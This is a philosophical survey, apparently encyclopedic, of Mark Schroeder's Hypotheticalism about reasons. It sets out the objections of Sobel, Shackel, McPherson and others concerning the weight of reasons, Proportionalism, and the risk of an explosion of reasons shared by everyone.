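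The theory may handle Lucille's case better. Fogal and Risberg (2023) report in *The weight of reasons* that one of Schroeder's few examples of a reason to place weight on a reason is that everyone shares it. If everyone has a reason not to kill, that reason would have an advantage over Lucille's reason to stake out her victims. But as Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way have objected, this doesn't explain how one idiosyncratic reason can outweigh another, and Margaret's reasons to build and to save may both be idiosyncratic.

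Ronnie's case is harder for Schroeder because Ronnie's reason to go to the party does seem weightier the more he likes dancing. To explain this, Schroeder needs a reason, shared by everyone, to place more weight on reasons that come from stronger desires. But that shared reason would also favour Margaret's spacecraft, so Schroeder would need another reason to counteract it.

### Can Schroeder keep Proportionalism out?

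Sobel sets the two-part definition aside and argues that Schroeder's other commitments bring back most of Proportionalism. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of getting what she wants if she does nothing. One action would raise the chance to 51%, and another would lower it to 49%. By Schroeder's definition of promotion, she has a reason to do the first and none to do the second. Any reason outweighs no reason, so the reason for the more effective action must be weightier. The same is true of any two actions when one would raise her chance above what it would be if she did nothing and the other would lower it.

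| Chance if she does nothing | Reason for the 49% action? | Reason for the 51% action? | Which reason is weightier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Yes | Depends on right-kind reasons |
| 50% | No | Yes | The one for the 51% action |
| 60% | No | No | There is nothing to compare |

If the woman would have a 40% chance by doing nothing, Schroeder's theory allows him to say that the reason for the 49% action is weightier. Sobel thinks Schroeder can resist this part of Proportionalism only by saying this, and finds the claim very hard to believe. That starting chance seems irrelevant to which of the two actions is better.

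Schroeder could concede, without giving up his view, that when two actions serve the same desire, there is always a weightier reason for the more effective one. He could even say that everyone who deliberates has a reason to weigh actions this way. Sobel's figures rank actions that serve a single desire. They don't show that doubling an action's effectiveness doubles the weight of the reason for it, or that Margaret's reasons to pursue her Martian scene outweigh her reasons to do anything else. Her reasons to pursue the scene could all have very little weight and still rank by effectiveness.

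Sobel's argument about strength of desire threatens Schroeder's view more directly. If someone wants chocolate ice cream and also wants vanilla, a Humean can conclude only that she has some reason to get each. If she *prefers* chocolate, a Humean can naturally conclude that she has more reason to get chocolate. A Humean who starts from preferences therefore gets both the reasons and a ranking of them.

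Sobel thinks Schroeder should start with preferences rather than bare desires, because Schroeder's account of desire appeals to what a person finds salient and what motivates her. If someone wants to avoid both waterboarding and death but can avoid only one, those two desires do not explain which she will choose, but her preference does. Schroeder could answer that Ronnie's liking for dancing is enough to explain why he has a reason, and that the reason's weight is a separate question. Sobel suspects that the main attraction of bare desires is that they leave room to reject Proportionalism.

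Evers adopts a version of Sobel's suggestion. He thinks the felt intensity of a desire is a poor guide to weight, since a person may crave a mountain of chocolate and still judge that she has little reason to eat it. He proposes that an agent has more reason to do one thing than another if and only if she prefers it, or would prefer it if her relevant beliefs were true. Margaret might prefer some other project once she understood her chances of reaching Mars. But Lucille could be well informed and still prefer murder, so the proposal doesn't help Schroeder with her case.

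Sobel also finds an asymmetry in Schroeder's theory. To decide whether Ronnie has a reason, Schroeder looks at what Ronnie actually wants, without asking whether it is correct to want it. To decide how weighty the reason is, he looks at how much weight it is correct to place on it, not how much Ronnie actually places. Schroeder can reply that both answers ultimately depend on actual desires, since he explains correctness through reasons and reasons through what people want. Weight depends on desires less directly because the question of weight contains an "ought". Evers is unconvinced, because whether something counts in favour of an action seems as normative a question as how much it counts.

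Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, argues that the burden of proof is on Schroeder because Proportionalism is the intuitive view for Humeans. According to Rieder, they should give it up only if it has a serious problem or there is a better alternative, and Schroeder has shown neither. But Lucille's case looks like a serious problem to anyone not already committed to the Humean Theory. Whether Schroeder has a better alternative depends on whether his definition works.

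### Shackel's two problems

Shackel's first problem, which he calls vacuity, is that the definition may rank almost nothing. He compares it with a standard definition of addition that has the same form. The base clause says what it is to add 1 to a number, and every larger sum is defined in terms of a smaller one. To work out 1 + 4, one goes back to 1 + 3, then 1 + 2, getting closer at each step to 1 + 1, which the base clause settles.

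Weight Recursion has no such direction. It replaces a comparison between two sets of reasons with a comparison between two sets of reasons about how to weigh them, and nothing guarantees that repeating this step will ever lead to a comparison between a non-empty set and an empty one. If it never does, we can conclude from the definition only that any non-empty set of reasons outweighs an empty one.

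In the Grabit story, the considerations are ordinary facts about brothers and Bangkok, and they plausibly run out. It is much less clear that they do in Margaret's case. After two steps, the definition requires reasons to give more weight to the reasons for favouring her savings than to the reasons for favouring her spacecraft. Shackel finds such reasons almost incomprehensible, and each would have to be a fact that helps explain why an action promotes someone's desire. If there are no such reasons, neither side has any and there is still no ranking, whereas if every fact were a reason for everyone to do everything, both sides would always have some.

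Schroeder, who refereed Shackel's paper, agreed that his definition does not work back towards its base in the standard way, but he remained confident that it captures the most important structural fact about weight. The Grabit story supports that broader idea but does not show that the definition can rank Margaret's reasons.

Shackel's other problem, consonance, is that the definition doesn't fit the principles it is supposed to support. How much weight it is correct to place on a reason depends on what one is deliberating about. When deciding whether to see the dentist, it is correct to place more weight on a toothache than on dry soil, but when deciding whether to water the plants, it is correct to place more weight on the dry soil. If weight does not depend on the decision, each reason outweighs the other, which is a contradiction.

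Schroeder can avoid this by comparing only reasons for the same action. But then he cannot compare Margaret's reasons for building a spacecraft with her reasons against it, and what she ought to do depends on that comparison. Shackel thinks that technical repairs may be possible, such as building up from comparisons between small sets of reasons, but that each would need a justification a Humean could accept.

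Comparisons between people raise a similar difficulty. In an example from Fogal and Risberg, Anna's reason to rescue a drowning child is stronger than Jens's reason to comfort a frightened one. Schroeder's account does not seem to cover this comparison, because it concerns how one person should weigh her own reasons in deliberation.

Fogal and Risberg also cite a case from Risberg's *Weighting Surprise Parties* (2015). The fact that there is a surprise party next door may be a reason for someone to go in. She can place weight on this fact only if she knows about the party, but once she knows, the fact is no longer a reason to go in. The reason may be a good one even though it can never be correct for her to place weight on it.

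Schroeder explains a reason's weight by how much weight it is correct to place on it. Fogal and Risberg agree with David Enoch that this is backwards, since it seems correct to place more weight on a reason because it is weightier. On their view, a reason supports an action, and its weight is the amount of support it provides. They leave open how much support any particular fact provides. An opponent of the Humean Theory could say that Margaret's reason provides little or no support because a catalogue scene on Mars isn't worth much. Schroeder cannot say this, since on his theory a person can have a reason to pursue something that is not worth wanting.

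## Reasons shared by everyone, and the risk of a reason for everything

Schroeder's theory of weight relies on reasons that everyone shares, but it is not obvious that a Humean can accept any such reasons. If reasons come from desires, and people want different things, their reasons should differ too. The too-few-reasons objection is that the Humean Theory therefore leaves out reasons that people plainly have. Schroeder makes it so easy to have a reason mainly to answer this objection.

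### What the Humean Theory seems to leave out

Katie's need for help seems to be a reason to help her, even for people who dislike her or have never thought about her. In his article, Schroeder describes Liz, who doesn't care about morality, other people's pain or whether anyone approves of her. If torturing children is wrong, that still seems to be a reason for her not to do it.

Schroeder mentions three philosophers who kept the Humean Theory and gave up something about morality instead. J. L. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong. Gilbert Harman concluded that wrongness is relative to the people who have reasons to act accordingly. Philippa Foot concluded that an act can be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason not to, though she later abandoned this view. An opponent can instead argue that, since Liz obviously has a reason, the Humean Theory is false.

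Some moral reasons belong only to particular people. In another of Schroeder's examples, Larry has walked out on his wife and infant daughter, Anne, and doesn't care how they are. The fact that Anne is his daughter is a reason for him to support her, but not for anybody else. Schroeder thinks this reason derives from a more general one, which everyone has, to make sure any children they bring into the world have a good life. If so, a Humean who can explain the reasons everyone shares can explain Larry's too.

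### One reason, several desires

Schroeder's explanation begins with Susan, who wants a cup of coffee. The lounge has coffee, and this fact is a reason for her to go there. But philosophers tend to gather where there is coffee, and Susan also wants to talk to some of them about an idea of hers. The same fact helps explain why going would promote this desire too. If she lost only one of these desires, she would still have the reason.

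Susan's reason is overdetermined because either of two desires would be enough to explain it. This is possible only because Schroeder treats desires as background conditions. If her desires were part of her reasons, she would have two reasons, one that included wanting coffee and another that included wanting to talk.

Schroeder suggests that moral reasons are *massively* overdetermined. Almost any desire a person could have would be enough to explain why Katie's need is a reason to help her. People with completely different desires would then share this reason, as long as each of them wanted something. Evers reports that Schroeder isn't worried about creatures that want nothing, because he doubts that they would be agents.

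David Velleman had already proposed another way for a Humean to explain shared reasons. He argued that every agent must want a certain thing in order to be an agent, and that this common desire gives everyone the same reasons. Schroeder objected in the book that this requires strong assumptions about what it takes to be an agent. He also objected that the reason to help Katie would still depend on one particular desire, whereas there seems to be no desire whose absence would free someone from that reason. McPherson points out that Schroeder's own explanation therefore requires every agent to have at least two suitable desires, because an agent who had only one and lost it would lose the reason.

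Schroeder's main example of how almost any desire could explain the same reason concerns belief. Mary wants new shoes. If she is wrong about some proposition, however unrelated to shoes, that mistake might lead to a second, and then a third, until one of them prevents her from getting the shoes. So her desire for shoes gives her a reason to believe the proposition only if it is true, and any other desire would give her the same reason.

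Gregory works out a moral example on Schroeder's behalf. Gregory's desire for a comfortable journey to work gave him a reason to make friends. Murderers find it harder to make friends, so the same desire gives him a reason not to murder anyone.

Schroeder's relaxed standard for promotion is meant to let these very weak connections count. He thinks it is not incredible that behaving morally promotes nearly any desire as much as Compromise promotes getting home by six when its chance of success is tiny. If Proportionalism were true, a reason so weakly connected to a desire would carry little weight. But a reason not to commit murder should be strong, and equally strong for everyone, so Schroeder needs to reject Proportionalism here as well as in Lucille's case.

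### McPherson's explosion argument

McPherson argues that a standard relaxed enough to give everyone a reason to help Katie will give everyone a reason for everything. Schroeder writes at one point that if you want to get home on time, you have a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting you there. But scratching your ear, running the other way and trying to drive off a cliff all have some chance of getting you home on time. If chances are degrees of belief, then on a standard view only logical falsehoods should get a probability of zero. If chances are objective features of the world, there is a tiny chance that a quantum miracle will carry you home whatever you do.

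Mary's case has the same problem. McPherson imagines looking for his keys, which are in the kitchen, while wrongly believing that Amy has them. If he also wrongly believes that Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find the keys. If he had known that she was far away, he would not have looked there. So if remote possibilities give Mary a reason to believe truths, they also give her a reason to believe falsehoods.

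This does not yet establish what McPherson calls explosion, the result that *every fact* gives every agent a reason to do every action. Everyone might have some reason to scratch an ear even if Katie's need is not one. Schroeder must hold that Katie's need helps explain why helping her promotes the desires of any agent, even one who is interested only in shoes. To argue for explosion, McPherson conjectures that any notion of explanation loose enough to allow this will also let her need help explain why *harming* her promotes those desires.

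The conjecture is plausible. Helping Katie might get Mary her shoes if Katie knew a good shop. Harming Katie might get Mary her shoes if Katie wanted the last pair, and Katie's need for help might make her easy to keep away from the shop. Neither story is likely, but if the first is enough to give Mary a reason to help Katie, it is hard to see why the second is not enough to give her a reason to harm Katie.

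The official definition of promotion, which compares an action with doing nothing, is more selective than the "some chance" standard. Under that definition, the driver has no reason to drive off a cliff to get home on time. If she does nothing, she stays at work, where a colleague might offer her a lift or, if miracles count, a miracle could get her home. Her chance of being home on time is then tiny, but it is still higher than if she drives off the cliff.

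Explosion would therefore have to come from her other desires. If she wants never to fill in another tax return, for example, driving off the cliff makes that much more likely. Suppose someone has ten desires, and a given action is as likely to raise the chance of satisfying each one as to lower it, independently of the rest. The probability that it raises none of them is 1 in 1,024. This is only a rough illustration, because real actions probably have no effect on many desires. It shows how people with many desires could have some reason to do nearly anything, even on the official definition, but not that they would all share the same reasons.

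Evers thinks the official definition gives too few shared reasons. Most things people want, such as an ice cream or a visit to their parents, have little to do with Katie. Helping her could conceivably lead to an ice cream, but the definition requires that helping her make an ice cream more likely overall than doing nothing would. Evers makes a similar point about Mary, who may be no more likely to get new shoes if she believes some abstract truth of metaphysics than if she doesn't.

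Reasons to refrain from acting are a further difficulty. Behrends and DiPaolo used the example of Austin, who gets what he wants only by keeping still, to show that on the official definition nobody ever has a reason to do nothing. Many moral reasons are reasons not to do something, and a person can avoid murdering anyone by sitting in an armchair all afternoon. On that definition, Gregory's desire for a comfortable journey cannot give him a reason to sit there. Schroeder could add that a fact counts against an action when it helps explain why the action would make something the agent wants less likely. This addition would be natural, but it would also supply reasons against a great many harmless actions.

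In his reply to critics, Schroeder says he doesn't accept the "some chance" standard, though he admits the book suggests it. He is also far from sure that the comparison with doing nothing is right. Later work has not settled the matter. Elson (2019) uses the name "probabilism about promotion" for the view that promoting an outcome simply is raising its probability. *Probabilistic promotion revisited* concludes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of this kind.

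McPherson sets three conditions for a better account. It must produce some shared reasons without producing explosion. There must be grounds, beyond its usefulness to the theory, for thinking that it correctly describes how facts bear on desires. And the shared reasons must roughly match ordinary morality. McPherson thinks it is wishful to expect this match, because the ideas of promotion and explanation are not specifically about morality. Relaxing these ideas should make it easier to find reasons to harm Katie as well as to help her.

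### Having a reason and being moved by it

If reasons are this plentiful, hardly any of them affect what people do. Sobel thinks this is a problem for Schroeder's account of desire, on which people who want something find the things that promote it salient and motivating. Since Schroeder also thinks that nearly every option promotes something a person wants, his account implies that nearly every option is salient and motivating, which can't be right.

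Part of the answer is that a person can have a reason without being moved by it. Whether Mary has a reason to help Katie depends on whether helping would promote something Mary wants, even if she doesn't know it would. According to McPherson's summary, Schroeder holds that a desire directs a person's attention to what would promote its object, given what she believes. Mary doesn't know that helping Katie could lead to the shoes, so her desire for shoes doesn't make her notice Katie.

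This does not help with the reasons people know about. Someone can know that cars contain iron, want to be well nourished and feel no inclination to eat a car. Schroeder would have to say that desires draw attention only to some of the ways of satisfying them, presumably the more promising ones. That seems true, and it fits his view that most reasons are not worth considering. It also means Liz's indifference to torture does not show that she has no reason to avoid it.

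### What explosion would do to weight

An excess of reasons need not by itself defeat Hypotheticalism. Schroeder could extend his conversational explanation to all of them and say that claims about these reasons sound false because the reasons are so weak. But this requires some reasons to be weaker than others, and an explosion of reasons would prevent his theory of weight from delivering that result.

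The theory's recursive definition starts from the principle that some reasons outweigh no reasons. To compare Lucille's reason to stake out a victim with her reason to leave him alone, we have to ask what reasons everyone shares for placing more weight on one or the other. Placing weight on a reason is itself an action, so if every fact is a reason for everyone to do every action, everyone shares reasons to place more weight on the first and also reasons to place more weight on the second.

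We then have to ask which of these shared reasons deserve more weight, and there will again be reasons on both sides. However often we repeat the question, we never reach a side with no reasons, so the starting principle never applies. Schroeder accepts that no reason would then be weightier than any other, and calls this catastrophic. Lucille's reason to stake out her victim would be neither weightier nor lighter than her reason to leave him alone, and the reason to eat a car would no longer be a poor one.

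Even incomplete explosion has this effect if there are always shared reasons for placing more weight on each side. Having too few shared reasons would not help, because the definition also gives no ranking when both sides are empty. For the theory to work, the shared reasons must eventually run out on one side but not the other, and in a way that makes Lucille's reason the lighter one. It is hard to see why any standard of promotion would distribute them this way.

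Schroeder agrees that this is the fundamental tension in his project. Promotion has to be weak enough to explain moral reasons, but not so weak that it lets in too many shared reasons about weight. He writes, "I honestly don't know if this tightrope walk can be carried off." He thinks finding out will require him to explain particular moral reasons in detail, which he had hoped to avoid in the book. McPherson expects that philosophers will have to choose between Hypotheticalism and agent-neutral reasons, and that anyone who chooses Hypotheticalism will also lose Schroeder's account of weight.

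### Retreating to moral agents

Schroeder thinks he can give up some of his bolder claims and keep the spirit of the theory. He takes up a distinction that Shafer-Landau (2012) draws in *Three problems for Schroeder’s hypotheticalism* between an ambitious and a modest version of the claim about shared reasons. On the ambitious version, practically any desire can explain a moral reason, so Ronnie's love of dancing could explain why he has a reason to help Katie. On the modest version, each agent needs only some desire that can explain the reason, and Ronnie's love of dancing need not be the one that explains his.

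Schroeder now prefers the modest version. He concedes that this puts him in much the same position as Velleman, since both must show that agents are bound to have suitable desires. He still hopes to avoid making the reason depend on any single desire.

He also doubts that moral reasons apply to everyone who has reasons. Children and some intelligent animals seem to act for reasons although they cannot appreciate moral ones. He therefore suggests explaining only why all *moral agents* share moral reasons. Being a moral agent takes more than being able to act for a reason, so it may be easier to show that moral agents must have certain desires.

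Schroeder sketches one such explanation without committing himself to it. When morality requires something of a person, other people have reasons to expect it of her and to censure her if she fails. The explanation would first have to show why all moral agents have reasons to expect such behaviour of each other, and then why each of them has a reason to meet these expectations. A desire for esteem, love or approval, or a desire not to be despised, would be enough for the second step. Schroeder doubts that this could fully explain moral reasons, but hopes that it is one of several overlapping explanations.

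Liz is a problem for this explanation, because Schroeder introduced her as someone who doesn't care about approval. Unless she minds being despised or has some other social desire, the explanation gives her no reason not to torture children. Schroeder could reply that she is not a moral agent. But Liz, unlike a small child, may fully understand what morality requires. The too-few-reasons objection began with the conviction that someone like her has a reason anyway.

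The book already contained two other possible fallback positions. One, which Schroeder calls Aristotelian, counts a reason as agent-neutral if all possible human agents share it. McPherson observes that, on this view, an intelligent but diabolical Martian might understand Katie's situation as well as anyone and still have no reason to help her. He also thinks that reasons shared by all possible humans are only slightly easier to find than reasons shared by all possible agents.

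The other retreat is a crude relativism, on which a reason counts as agent-neutral if the agents "around here" share it. McPherson sees no good motive for stopping there. A Humean who shrinks the group this far might as well shrink it to one person, whose reason it would be absurd to call agent-neutral. Schroeder replies that "there is a reason to do it" normally concerns a group that the context determines and that includes the speaker. He thinks this explains why "if something is wrong, there is a reason not to do it" is true in any context, and that a view limiting the group to the speaker cannot.

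*Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality* argues that Schroeder's theory does not make moral reasons agent-neutral enough, and that the available repairs lead towards a more modest kind of objectivity. Even a roughly universal morality might then lack features that people want morality to have. For example, Evers notes that many philosophers think what Liz desires has nothing to do with whether she has a reason not to torture children, but even the most ambitious version of Hypotheticalism makes her reason depend on the fact that refraining would help her get something she wants.

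A smaller group also affects the theory of weight. Schroeder says he assumed that every agent counts as a deliberator only for convenience, so he could let weight depend instead on the reasons that moral agents share, or that humans share. But all humans share any reason that all agents share, and they may share others. Shrinking the group can therefore only add to the shared reasons about weight, which makes it harder for one side to run out of them. Using a smaller group eases the fundamental tension only if Schroeder also adopts a stricter standard of promotion, which would make it harder to explain why everyone in the group has a reason to help Katie.
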